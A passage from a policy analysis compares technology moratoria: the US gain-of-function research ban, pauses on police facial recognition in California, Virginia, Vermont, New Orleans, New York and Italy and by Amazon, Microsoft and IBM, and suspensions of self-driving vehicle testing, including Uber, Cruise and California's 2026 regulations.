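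The White House gave the origin of COVID-19 as one reason for the order, stating in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* that a laboratory incident had probably caused the pandemic. Scientists still disagree about this, and Fierce Biotech called the theory unsupported in its headline, *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. Belief in a laboratory origin clearly made a ban more attractive to the administration. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the argument over COVID-19's origin was already years old when the Biden administration chose more review instead of a ban in 2024.

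The change in officials better explains the timing. Kennedy and Bhattacharya had both blamed gain-of-function research for the pandemic before they took office. But their views did not guarantee quick or consistent action. The administration missed its deadline by almost 11 months and chose Jeffery Taubenberger, a longtime supporter of the research, to lead NIAID.

Dissatisfaction with the earlier reviews probably shaped the new review body more than it contributed to the ban. The White House complained that past policies had relied on researchers to report their own work and lacked independent oversight. The new policy responds directly to the lack of oversight by creating a single review body with the power to audit. It still relies on self-reporting, however, because the process begins with a scientist's own statement.

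These causes are hard to separate with only two pauses to compare. A ban seems unlikely to have happened without officials who already wanted one, and criticism of P3CO had already identified faults for them to correct.

### How long the ban could last

The ban will bind scientists who depend on federal grants once agencies write it into their awards. But it's easy to undo, because a later president could revoke the order and OSTP could replace the policy without a vote in Congress. OSTP must also review the policy at least every four years. Preparation did little to protect the 2024 policy, which Trump ordered replaced the day before institutions were due to start following it. The limits on funding research in countries of concern may last longer, because the order bases them partly on a 2023 statute.

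Politics may protect the ban more than law does. An administration that ended it would have to fund research its predecessor had called too dangerous, and would take the blame for any accident. That would not deter a president who thought the ban was holding back vaccines, particularly during an outbreak.

A House bill from July 2025 would write the executive order into law, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which reached the Senate calendar that September, would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk life-science research. Because the board would be created by statute, a president could not abolish it without Congress. Congress could also give it the power to block grants, which the current review body lacks.

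A ban on privately funded work would need Congress too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, apart from the select agent rules. Trump's order gave OSTP until November 1, 2025, to develop a strategy for private research and propose any legislation it required. Almost nine months after that deadline, the government acknowledged in the new policy that stopping all such research would take further legislation, and promised a working group to explore the options.

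## Police facial recognition: laws with end dates and companies that waited for Congress

Pauses on biological research lasted until someone met a condition, but pauses on police facial recognition have often had a fixed end date, which has rarely led to new rules. California's three-year ban lapsed in 2023 with nothing to replace it. Italy's parliament has extended its moratorium twice. Amazon paused police use for a year to give Congress time to legislate, then extended the pause indefinitely when Congress had not acted.

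### How police use the technology and where it goes wrong

Police use facial recognition mainly to identify unknown people. An officer uploads a picture, perhaps from a shop's security camera, and the software converts the face into numbers and returns the closest matches from a database, such as one of arrest photographs. In real-time use, the software compares each face that passes cameras in a public place with a list of wanted people. Los Angeles police credited the technology with identifying suspects in gang crimes whose witnesses were too frightened to talk, according to *AB 1034* (2023), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

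Even a low error rate can produce false matches when software compares one face with a whole database. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in every 100,000, a search of a million photographs would return about ten false matches.

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tested 189 facial recognition programs and found that they misidentified people of colour up to 100 times as often as white men. NIST used clear pictures, whereas police often search with blurred or distant ones. Body camera footage is worse still, because the officer is moving and the wide lens distorts faces. A 2020 Purdue University dissertation recorded error rates as high as 100% when the wearer was in motion.

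By April 2023, American police were publicly known to have wrongly arrested five people, all Black men, after false matches. Detroit police jailed one of them, Robert Williams, over a burglary at a store he had not entered since 2014. The search printout carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, blamed a "sloppy" investigation rather than the software, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. He had a point, since detectives ignored the written warning. But if officers trust a match more than they should, better software will not prevent every wrongful arrest, and evidently neither will a written warning. Legislators could therefore suspend police use of the technology until it improved, or allow it and penalize misuse.

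### California's three-year ban

California's AB 1215, which paused the use of facial recognition with officers' cameras until a set date, took effect on January 1, 2020. It covered both live use and later searches of the footage. Samsel (2019) pointed out in *California Becomes Third State to Ban Facial Recognition Software* that police could still use the technology with any other camera, and that federal officers working in California could use it freely.

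The ban did close one common loophole by also prohibiting officers from asking another agency or a private company to run the search. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that San Francisco police had built a gun case with help from a facial recognition search, which another agency may have run for them, even though the city had its own, broader ban.

The end date was a late addition. Senators amended the bill twice before their final vote, first to make it expire in 2027, then to move that date up to 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power. The ACLU of Southern California, a civil liberties organisation, reported that the bill's author, Assembly member Phil Ting, had added the three-year limit. He probably did so to win votes. The bill did not require anyone to study the technology during those three years or draft a law to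 follow them.

The ban changed very little for the police. Axon, a leading maker of body cameras, had announced in June 2019 that it would not add facial recognition to them for the foreseeable future, so few officers could have used it even without the ban. This made the ban easier to pass but also limited what could be learned from it.

In 2022 Senator Steven Bradford tried to make the ban permanent with SB 1038. Staff of the Senate Public Safety Committee found no evidence that the ban had significantly hampered police work in its first two years. The bill still failed in the Senate, and the ban expired on January 1, 2023.

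Two bills followed that spring. AB 1034, by Assembly member Lori Wilson, would have restored the ban for ten years. The Assembly's privacy committee proposed cutting this to three so that legislators could revisit the fast-changing technology. More than 50 civil rights and social justice organisations supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it. AB 642, by Ting, who had written the original ban, would instead have regulated police use of facial recognition with every type of camera. It would have required agencies to have a written policy and prohibited arrests and search warrants based on a match alone.

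The privacy committee preferred the ban, but noted that legislators could reconcile the two bills. For example, they could have banned facial recognition on body cameras and regulated it everywhere else. Neither bill became law.

AB 1215 therefore lapsed. The committee's background paper for a 2020 hearing had described facial recognition in California as generally unregulated apart from that law, so its expiry left facial recognition on body cameras generally unregulated too. Several cities, including Oakland and Berkeley, had their own bans, but California appears to have had no statewide rule since.

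It is less clear that police made use of the lapse. The ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* warned that departments were "ready to pounce", but this was a campaign page, and Axon was still not selling facial recognition for body cameras. That obstacle weakened in December 2025, when Axon began a trial of the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada. If California's legislators had passed AB 1034 in its three-year form, the restored ban would have been due to expire on January 1, 2027, about a year after the trial began.

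### Bans with no end date in Virginia, Vermont and New Orleans

Virginia's ban, by contrast, would stay in place if the General Assembly did nothing. From July 2021, local police could not buy or use facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorised it.

The General Assembly passed an authorising statute the following year, and it took effect in July 2022. Police could use the technology for specified purposes, including identifying a suspect or a missing person. The software had to score at least 98% for correct matches in NIST's tests and perform similarly across demographic groups. Police could not cite a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, or use the software to track people in live video. An operator who ran an unauthorised search committed a crime.

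This was a binding rule, and police departments had a reason to accept it because they could not resume using facial recognition without one. But politics had also changed. Republicans won the governorship and the lower chamber in November 2021, between the two votes, and concern about violent crime was rising. A legislature with different priorities might have authorised police use whatever default the earlier law had set. Still, because the ban was in place, supporters of police use had to write a law to get it, and opponents could bargain over that law's terms.

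The same default had a different result in Vermont, where legislators in 2020 barred police from using facial recognition until the General Assembly authorised it, with a narrow exception connected to the state's drone law. In 2021 they added another exception, for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. They do not appear to have authorised general use, so the pause has become indefinite apart from these exceptions. Supporters of a permanent ban got most of what they wanted without having to win a vote to make it permanent.

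A ban with no end date can be shorter than a temporary one. The New Orleans city council banned police facial recognition indefinitely in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime and pressure from the mayor and the police, it voted 4–2 to allow searches in investigations of violent crime. The ban had lasted 19 months, roughly half as long as California's temporary ban.

New Orleans police then went beyond the new ordinance, which allowed searches for specific suspects but not continuous scanning. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had received automatic alerts for about two years from a private network of cameras that scanned faces in the street. The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April. A non-profit ran the cameras, so officers could use surveillance that their own department had no authority to run.

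### New York's schools and a study with consequences

Outside policing, New York State's moratorium on biometric identification in schools combined a date with a study. Legislators acted after a school district in Lockport, near Buffalo, switched on a facial recognition system meant to detect unwelcome visitors. The law, signed in December 2020, barred public and private schools from buying or using the technology until July 1, 2022, or until the state education commissioner authorised it, whichever came later.

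The last three words meant that the moratorium could last beyond the date but could not end before it. The commissioner could not authorise anything until the state's technology office had studied the subject in consultation with the education department, so schools would have to wait if the office was late.

The office published its report in August 2023, more than a year after the law's deadline. That September the commissioner, Betty Rosa, prohibited facial recognition in schools and left decisions about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers, to be made locally.

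California's legislators could have had the same delay and still lost their ban. New York's study had consequences because an official had to act on it before use of the technology could resume. Schools were also a weaker opponent than the police, because few had bought the technology and nobody could claim its use in schools had helped solve murders. The same design might not have ended in a prohibition if applied to policing.

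### Italy extends a moratorium and writes a law for the police

Italy has the longest-running dated pause on facial recognition among these cases. In December 2021 its parliament barred private companies and public bodies from using video surveillance with facial recognition in places open to the public. The ban was to end on December 31, 2023, or sooner if parliament passed a law on the subject. Violators faced fines similar to those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, according to *Italy introduces a moratorium on video surveillance systems that use facial recognition* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups.

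The moratorium largely exempted police, who could use such systems if the data protection authority approved each case. Courts and prosecutors needed no approval. EDRi thought this exemption might leave Italians worse off. The authority had previously stopped police from using real-time systems because no law permitted them, and police could now cite the moratorium as their legal basis.

In November 2022 the authority enforced the moratorium against two municipalities, rebuking them for experimenting with facial recognition and smart glasses, according to Reuters' *Italy outlaws facial recognition tech, except to fight crime* (2022). In May 2023 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, proposed more facial recognition in Rome, Milan and Naples. Filippo Sensi, an opposition politician, replied that he would fight to turn the moratorium into a ban, according to Biometric Update's *Italy considers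 new biometric surveillance pilots*.

Italy's parliament gave neither side a law and instead moved the end date to December 31, 2025, and then to December 31, 2027. The second extension was an amendment to the *Milleproroghe*, a decree that Italian governments issue each year to postpone assorted deadlines. The Senate's briefing on the measure also covered divers' registration and postal subsidies, and its budget staff had no comments on the extension. Extending the pause took one short paragraph, while a full law would have required parliament to decide which shops, stadiums and town halls could scan people's faces.

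Parliament was also late. The old end date was December 31, 2025, but the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2026), Italy's official journal, did not publish the law containing the extension until the end of February. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato Decreto Milleproroghe 2026* (2026) explains that amendments of this kind take effect the day after publication. The moratorium may therefore have lapsed for two months, during which a supermarket that scanned its customers would have been subject only to the ordinary privacy rules.

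Those rules are stricter than California's default. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian civil society groups, noted that the GDPR requires anyone planning to process biometric data to first assess the risks to people's rights. The coalition wants a total ban but welcomed the extension as a minimum protection.

### What the Italian police did in the meantime

Since 2021, Italian police had been able to use a facial recognition system at Rome's Olympic Stadium. *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026) found that the system's cameras took seven photographs of each person who entered while it was on. The system kept the photographs for seven days with the name, date of birth and seat number from the person's ticket. After a crime, an operator could upload a picture of a suspect and search for that face among everyone who had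 attended.

The data protection authority had approved a narrower stadium system in 2016, under older law. The authority first inspected the new system in August 2024, three years after installation. In March 2025 Piantedosi told the Senate that the technology complied with privacy rules. On May 28 the authority told his ministry that the system lacked an adequate legal basis, and the ministry suspended it the next day.

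EDRi had feared that police would treat the moratorium as permission. The authority's finding suggests that the moratorium did not give police a sufficient legal basis for this system. But the system ran for about four years before the authority stopped it, so the requirement for case-by-case approval had little effect until someone checked whether police were complying. The Interior Ministry has refused to disclose how often police identified anyone with the system, and Rete Diritti Umani Digitali reports that officials have repeatedly cited state secrecy when refusing its requests for information.

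Italy's police eventually got a law because European rules gave the government a reason to write one. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people or victims of abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent terrorist threat, or to identify suspects in certain serious crimes (Magenta, 2026, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*). A country can use these exceptions only after passing a national law that sets out who authorises each use. Italy had no such law, so its police could not use real-time recognition until the government wrote one.

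Giorgia Meloni's government approved a decree on August 4, 2026. The approved version requires a public prosecutor to authorise real-time facial recognition for up to 15 days, which can be extended by up to 15 more, and to specify the area and the people sought, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition and beyond* reports that a prosecutor must also review searches of recorded footage.

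The data protection authority won some changes to earlier drafts. The government had planned to convert the faces of everyone at a sensitive event into biometric data in advance. After the authority objected that this broke the AI Act, the government reportedly agreed to store ordinary photographs for seven days and convert them only after a crime. The authority made less progress on data that police collect without authorisation. Police must delete this data unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis", and the August text did not specify what would count as one.

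The rules took effect on September 30 (Zazoom, *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA*, 2026), and by the next day Italy had switched on real-time recognition (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, 2026). The decree concerns police work, so it probably isn't the general law that would end the moratorium early. Shops and most public bodies remain under the ban until the end of 2027.

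Italy therefore had two defaults at once. Parliament postponed its decision on shops and town halls, which would eventually be free to use the technology if parliament did nothing. The government produced a detailed law on police use, which was barred without one, about 18 months after the European ban began. The comparison is imperfect because the government had to bring Italian law into line with the AI Act anyway, and its own ministry wanted the technology. Still, the ministry would have had less need of a law if the European rules had allowed police use by default.

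### Amazon, Microsoft and IBM

Over a few days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police. Campaigners had been asking for this since at least 2018, when the ACLU and nearly 100 other organisations called on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments.

IBM went furthest, telling Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition to police or anyone else. Amazon announced a one-year stop on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis software, and said this would give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

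Congress passed no such law during Amazon's one-year pause. On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before the pause was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely, according to the ACLU (2021). The company declined to explain its decision or say what would end the new pause. Microsoft's policy also had no end date, but it did state a condition for ending.

These moratoria covered only some uses of facial recognition. Amazon continued to supply organisations that search for human trafficking victims and commercial customers such as the National Football League, according to GeekWire. Its restriction applied to police who compared faces in criminal investigations, not to every use of Rekognition by a law enforcement agency. In early 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the Federal Bureau of Investigation was starting a project to analyse images and video with Rekognition. Amazon denied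 that this broke its policy.

IBM's exit from facial recognition was also limited. In 2023 it took on a contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that was to include facial matching for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that the contract was consistent with its 2020 policy, which opposed mass surveillance and general-purpose products. Critics said IBM was returning to the business it had left, but IBM had written the policy and could decide how to interpret it.

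The core promises seem to have held. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* for AB 1034 still listed all three companies in 2023 as refusing to sell face surveillance to law enforcement, and none of them appears to have announced a return to the US market. Congress does not appear to have passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft asked for, so Microsoft's pause could last indefinitely.

### Whether police turned to other suppliers

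Police could keep using facial recognition because specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI did not join the three companies' pause. Clearview built its database by collecting billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that 140 state and local agencies in California had used or tried its software.

That figure is weaker evidence of switching than it looks, because BuzzFeed's data ended in February 2020, four months before Amazon's pause. It shows that many departments already had an alternative. To establish that departments switched, researchers would need to track what Amazon's former police customers bought next, and nobody seems to have done so.

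Detroit police had used a system from DataWorks Plus since 2017, and they used it in 117 investigations in 2020, the year Amazon suspended police use of its own system. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2020 that the city's police had used facial recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009. The department had for years made vague and contradictory statements about whether it used the technology. In 2021 federal auditors found that 20 federal agencies had facial recognition programs and that 10 of those agencies planned to expand theirs.

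The companies' pause probably reduced police use very little, because most departments had never depended on Amazon, Microsoft or IBM. The ACLU recognised this limit when Amazon extended its pause, and called on legislators to end police use "entirely, regardless which company is selling it".

The pause may have mattered more as a signal that the technology was dangerous. California legislators cited the companies' refusals as evidence of this, and police have a harder time calling a ban extreme when Microsoft has declined their business. But the pause did not oblige Congress to legislate. Members who opposed new rules had nothing to fear from Amazon's deadline, since at worst Amazon would start selling again. Those who wanted police to have the technology could see that police already had it.

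### Does an end date put pressure on lawmakers?

| Pause | End its authors wrote | Default if nobody acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, officers' cameras | January 1, 2023 | Use with no statewide rule | Lapse; bills to renew or replace it failed |
| Virginia, local police | When a statute authorises use | Prohibition | Statute allowing regulated use, 2022 |
| Vermont, police | When the legislature authorises use | Prohibition | Narrow exception in 2021; general ban continued |
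| New Orleans, police | None | Prohibition | Council allowed searches for violent crime, 2022 |
| New York, schools | July 1, 2022, or the commissioner's authorisation after a study, whichever came later | Prohibition | Commissioner prohibited facial recognition, 2023 |
| Italy, private companies and most public bodies | December 31, 2023, or an earlier law | Use under general privacy law | Extended to 2025, then to 2027 |
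| Amazon, sales to US police | June 2021 | Amazon resumes sales | Indefinite extension |

Supporters of end dates can fairly claim that deadlines get legislators' attention. California's legislators considered a permanent ban the year before their temporary one expired, and the year after it expired they considered a renewal and a set of regulations. Italy's parliament returned to the subject whenever its moratorium's end date approached. Without a date, legislators might have ignored the subject for much longer.

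Despite this attention, none of the three pauses in the table that were set to expire automatically on a fixed date led to a law to replace it. In California, the police organisations only had to block a bill, and they were better off after the deadline than before it, as the gatekeeping model predicts. Their opponents lost even though they had the better evidence on the ban's drawbacks, because Senate staff could find hardly any evidence of them. In Italy, legislators voted to postpone the deadline, which was the easiest option.

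The pauses that kept the technology off until someone acted did better at preventing unregulated use, though that is a modest standard. Virginia passed a statute governing police use, with criminal penalties, and New York's commissioner had to make a decision. Seven cases are too few to prove that keeping the technology off by default was responsible, and the places differed in many other ways. Virginia and New Orleans both loosened their bans in 2022, when fear of crime was high, which suggests that the political mood mattered regardless of how the laws were designed.

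The best defence of California's end date is that the ban might not have passed without it. Legislators who would not vote for a permanent ban may accept a three-year one, and senators shortened AB 1215 twice before passing it. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a fixed date is a good way to end a ban.

People who want a permanent ban reply that an end date forces them to win the same argument twice, possibly at a worse moment. AB 1215 passed in 2019, and the first attempt to extend it came in 2022, when support for such limits had weakened. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali and the ACLU also argue that some harms would remain even if the software were perfect. If accurate face scanning frightens people away from protests, waiting for better accuracy won't prevent that harm. This is a strong objection to any pause whose stated purpose is to let the technology mature, but it doesn't show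 that permanent bans last, and the one in New Orleans did not.

The argument for regulating police use from the start is that rules like those in AB 642 would have applied to the searches police were actually running. California instead banned facial recognition for three years on only one type of camera, where it barely worked, and left it almost unregulated on all others. Rules like AB 642's might also have helped someone in Robert Williams's position, because a match alone could no longer have justified an arrest.

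The privacy committee doubted that police would obey, because it thought agencies had widely disregarded California's law on automatic licence plate readers for almost a decade. Police may disobey bans too, as the Olympic Stadium case shows, and the concern is mainly an argument for inspections and penalties. Virginia made misuse a crime, whereas the Detroit printout carried only a warning.

California's legislators could have combined a ban with regulation in 2019 by adding a sunrise clause to AB 1215. Minimum standards for police use of facial recognition would then have replaced the ban when it expired.

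## Self-driving vehicles: suspending one company and writing rules for all

Most pauses on self-driving vehicles in the United States have each applied to a single company. They ended when that company returned or gave up, usually with no new rule for other companies. The main exception is California's ban on heavy driverless vehicles, which applied to every developer. It ended in April 2026, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted binding regulations for the whole industry.

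A regulator can reinstate a suspended company once it decides that the company has fixed what went wrong. Writing a rule for the industry requires it to decide what every company must do, including those that have never had an accident. The regulator can reinstate the company without making that broader decision, and is under less pressure to make it once the company's cars are back on the road.

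### Uber's two stops

On March 24, 2017, a driver in Tempe, Arizona, failed to give way to one of Uber's self-driving test cars, and the collision tipped the Uber car onto its side. Nobody was seriously hurt. Uber stopped testing in Arizona, Pittsburgh and San Francisco, and restarted about three days later. Police blamed the other driver, so a short stop was defensible, but Uber alone decided when it had learned enough to resume.

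On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

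The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if a crash was unavoidable. Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched this off during tests to avoid radar interference. The last safeguard was the employee in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The previous autumn, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars.

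Uber halted all its road tests the next day and resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, on December 20, 2018. Its cars could run only in daylight and dry weather, with two employees in front and no passengers, according to Sherman (2018), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing*. Uber also limited them to a one-mile loop near its offices and to 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 in Tempe.

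Uber had changed the technology too. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, and its own software would now brake even when braking could only soften an impact. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Uber ran that test itself, but the NTSB agreed that several of the changes reduced the risk. The suspension therefore seems to have made Uber's testing safer, although no other developer had to adopt the same precautions.

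### What Arizona and Pennsylvania could do

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing in the state eight days after the crash. Uber closed its Arizona test operation that May and never returned. But Ducey's order applied only to Uber. In November 2019, the NTSB pointed out that other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had on the night of the crash. They did not have to submit an application if they kept an employee in the car.

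Pennsylvania officials said they could not suspend Uber's tests. State law required a human driver behind the wheel, and Uber had one, so the Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) had no power to stop the tests, according to Aupperlee in *Mayor, governor say they can't ban Uber from Pittsburgh streets*. A bill on self-driving vehicles had died in a state Senate committee the year before. Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, said he lacked the power too, and he showed little desire to stop the tests. He credited the industry with more than 1,500 local jobs and expected accidents as it developed.

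Formal power was not always necessary. Boston's mayor asked two other companies, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, to pause their tests, and both complied.

In July 2018, PennDOT acted without a new law by publishing guidance that invited developers to apply for a permit. Applicants had to describe how they trained test drivers and kept them attentive, and confirm that they had already tested in simulation and on closed courses. To test above 25 miles per hour, they needed either a second employee in the car or extra training for the driver.

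The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied. PennDOT asked each company for more information before approving its application. Uber received its permit before returning in December, and used two employees even though it stayed at 25 miles per hour.

The nonbinding guidance worked, at least for a while. PennDOT said this was because companies wanted the state's approval. That incentive was probably strongest just after a death, when a company testing without a permit would have looked reckless. PennDOT still had no way to stop a developer that didn't care about its reputation.

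### What the crash investigators asked for

The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It asked Arizona to require an application from anyone testing self-driving vehicles, and to have experts review each application before the state issued a permit. It also asked a national association of motor vehicle officials to encourage other states to do so.

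The NTSB addressed its main federal recommendation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards. NHTSA already invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety. Sixteen developers had done so by late 2019, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to make the assessments required and to check whether each company's precautions were adequate.

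NHTSA declined, arguing in a March 2020 letter that developers had not agreed on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach (NHTSA, 2020). The lack of an agreed standard did make it hard to judge whether a finished vehicle was safe enough to sell. But it was a weaker reason not to check test programmes, because officials do not need one to ask whether anyone is making sure the test driver watches the road.

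NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks the recommendations to Uber and the association as closed, but not those to NHTSA and Arizona.

### Which later rules the crash explains

PennDOT's 2018 guidance has the clearest link to the crash. Members of the task force that wrote it told NTSB investigators that the crash and the way Uber had conducted its tests had significantly influenced them.

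California approved its first rules for cars with nobody inside in February 2018, so the Tempe crash the following month did not influence them. The rules took effect in April, two weeks after the crash.

The Tempe crash may have added to the general concern that preceded the federal crash-reporting order of June 2021, but there is no good evidence that it produced the order. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) was a binding rule with a three-year term. It required named companies to report serious crashes within a day of learning about them, with penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day. NHTSA mentioned neither the Tempe crash nor NTSB's report among its reasons. The order also covered driver-assistance systems already on sale to the public, which had been involved in other fatal crashes, and NHTSA issued it after a change of administration.

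The order also differed from NTSB's proposal, which was for officials to review a company's precautions before it tested on public roads. NHTSA instead collects reports after crashes. It has since relaxed the requirements. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and need not report some minor ones, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In that notice, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting reports from 106 companies for another three years.

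Pennsylvania's law of November 2022 came more than four years after the crash. It requires developers to obtain a certificate from PennDOT, which gave the department some of the authority that the crash had shown it lacked in 2018. But the law also allowed companies to operate vehicles with nobody inside, which was what the industry wanted. Testing with a human driver was already lawful, and bills to regulate it had failed, but developers needed a statute before they could operate driverless vehicles. That need explains the law's timing at least as well as the crash does.

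As of July 2026, the federal government was still developing requirements for how self-driving vehicles should behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### Cruise loses its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

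On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. It called the cars an unreasonable risk and found that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended with the first stop, and that the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video.

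A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full recording, but that internet problems had probably interfered in some meetings. Employees who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. The firm blamed bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. A regulator has reason to suspend a company whether or not it meant to deceive, because the regulator depends on the company's account of what its cars did.

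In 2024, Cruise paid three penalties totaling about $2.1 million, a tiny sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. It paid $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports under the 2021 order. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

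Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept operating and expanding. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension was probably not the only cause, since robotaxis had lost money for years, but it delayed Cruise by more than a year when the company was already struggling to fund the work needed to compete.

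The DMV suspended Cruise without needing a new rule, and it never restored the company's driverless permits. Wider trouble with robotaxis that year did lead to some new rules. San Francisco's fire department had complained repeatedly that robotaxis blocked emergency crews. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777, which addressed emergency scenes and traffic violations. Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, had also written the state's temporary ban on facial recognition with police body cameras. The DMV based parts of its 2026 regulations on AB 1777.

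### The bar on heavy vehicles

When the DMV wrote its first testing rules in 2014, it excluded self-driving vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, a class that includes most freight trucks. The exclusion had no end date, so even a developer with an excellent safety record elsewhere could not test self-driving trucks on California's public roads until the DMV wrote rules for them.

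In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human in every heavy self-driving vehicle. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, supported it, citing safety and jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that the DMV already had enough authority and was preparing its own rules. He vetoed a similar bill the following year.

Neither veto allowed driverless trucks on the road, because the ban on heavy driverless vehicles was still in place. The unions lost the guarantee they wanted for the future, but in the meantime they kept a stricter rule than the one in the bill. If heavy driverless vehicles had been legal by default, a veto would have left the unions without any restriction on them.

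The same default also let the state take its time. The DMV formally proposed rules for heavy vehicles in April 2025 and adopted them on April 28, 2026, more than eleven years after it first excluded such vehicles. The technology was immature for much of that time, so some of the delay did little harm. But truck developers could do nothing except lobby to end it, and many opponents of driverless trucks were content with the delay.

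### What the 2026 regulations require

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles lift the bar on freight trucks and tighten the requirements for lighter vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

A manufacturer has to go through three stages.

1. It tests with a safety driver in the vehicle.
2. It tests with nobody at the wheel.
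3. It applies to operate commercially.

A manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles with light vehicles or 500,000 with heavy ones at each of the two testing stages. A truck developer therefore needs a million test miles before it can apply to operate commercially.

These distances can expose frequent, minor failures, but they are too short to demonstrate safety on their own because they provide almost no evidence about rare, severe failures. Traffic deaths in the United States run at a little over one per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have roughly a 0.6% chance of a fatal crash in 500,000 miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have about a 94% chance of driving that far without one.

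Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB. The test loop was 11.2 miles long, so if those were full laps, Uber had covered about 560,000 miles on that route with software that was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

The safety case is the more demanding requirement. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. A good reviewer would ask how the system handles pedestrians outside crosswalks and what happens if the safety driver stops paying attention. The protection this gives depends on whether the DMV has staff who can find the flaws in a developer's argument.

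The regulations also let California police send a manufacturer a Notice of AV Noncompliance when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation. Police had found it difficult to ticket a car with no driver. The notice appears to carry no fine of its own, so its effect depends on whether the DMV acts when notices accumulate.

In an emergency, local officials can mark off an area electronically (geofencing), and manufacturers must then direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes and keep their other vehicles out. Manufacturers must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give those crews a way to override the vehicle manually. Other provisions set standards for employees who assist vehicles remotely and require companies to report system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking.

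The DMV can now limit where, how fast and in what weather a company operates, and how many vehicles it runs. Regulators may be more willing to act on early signs of trouble if they can do so without shutting down a whole business.

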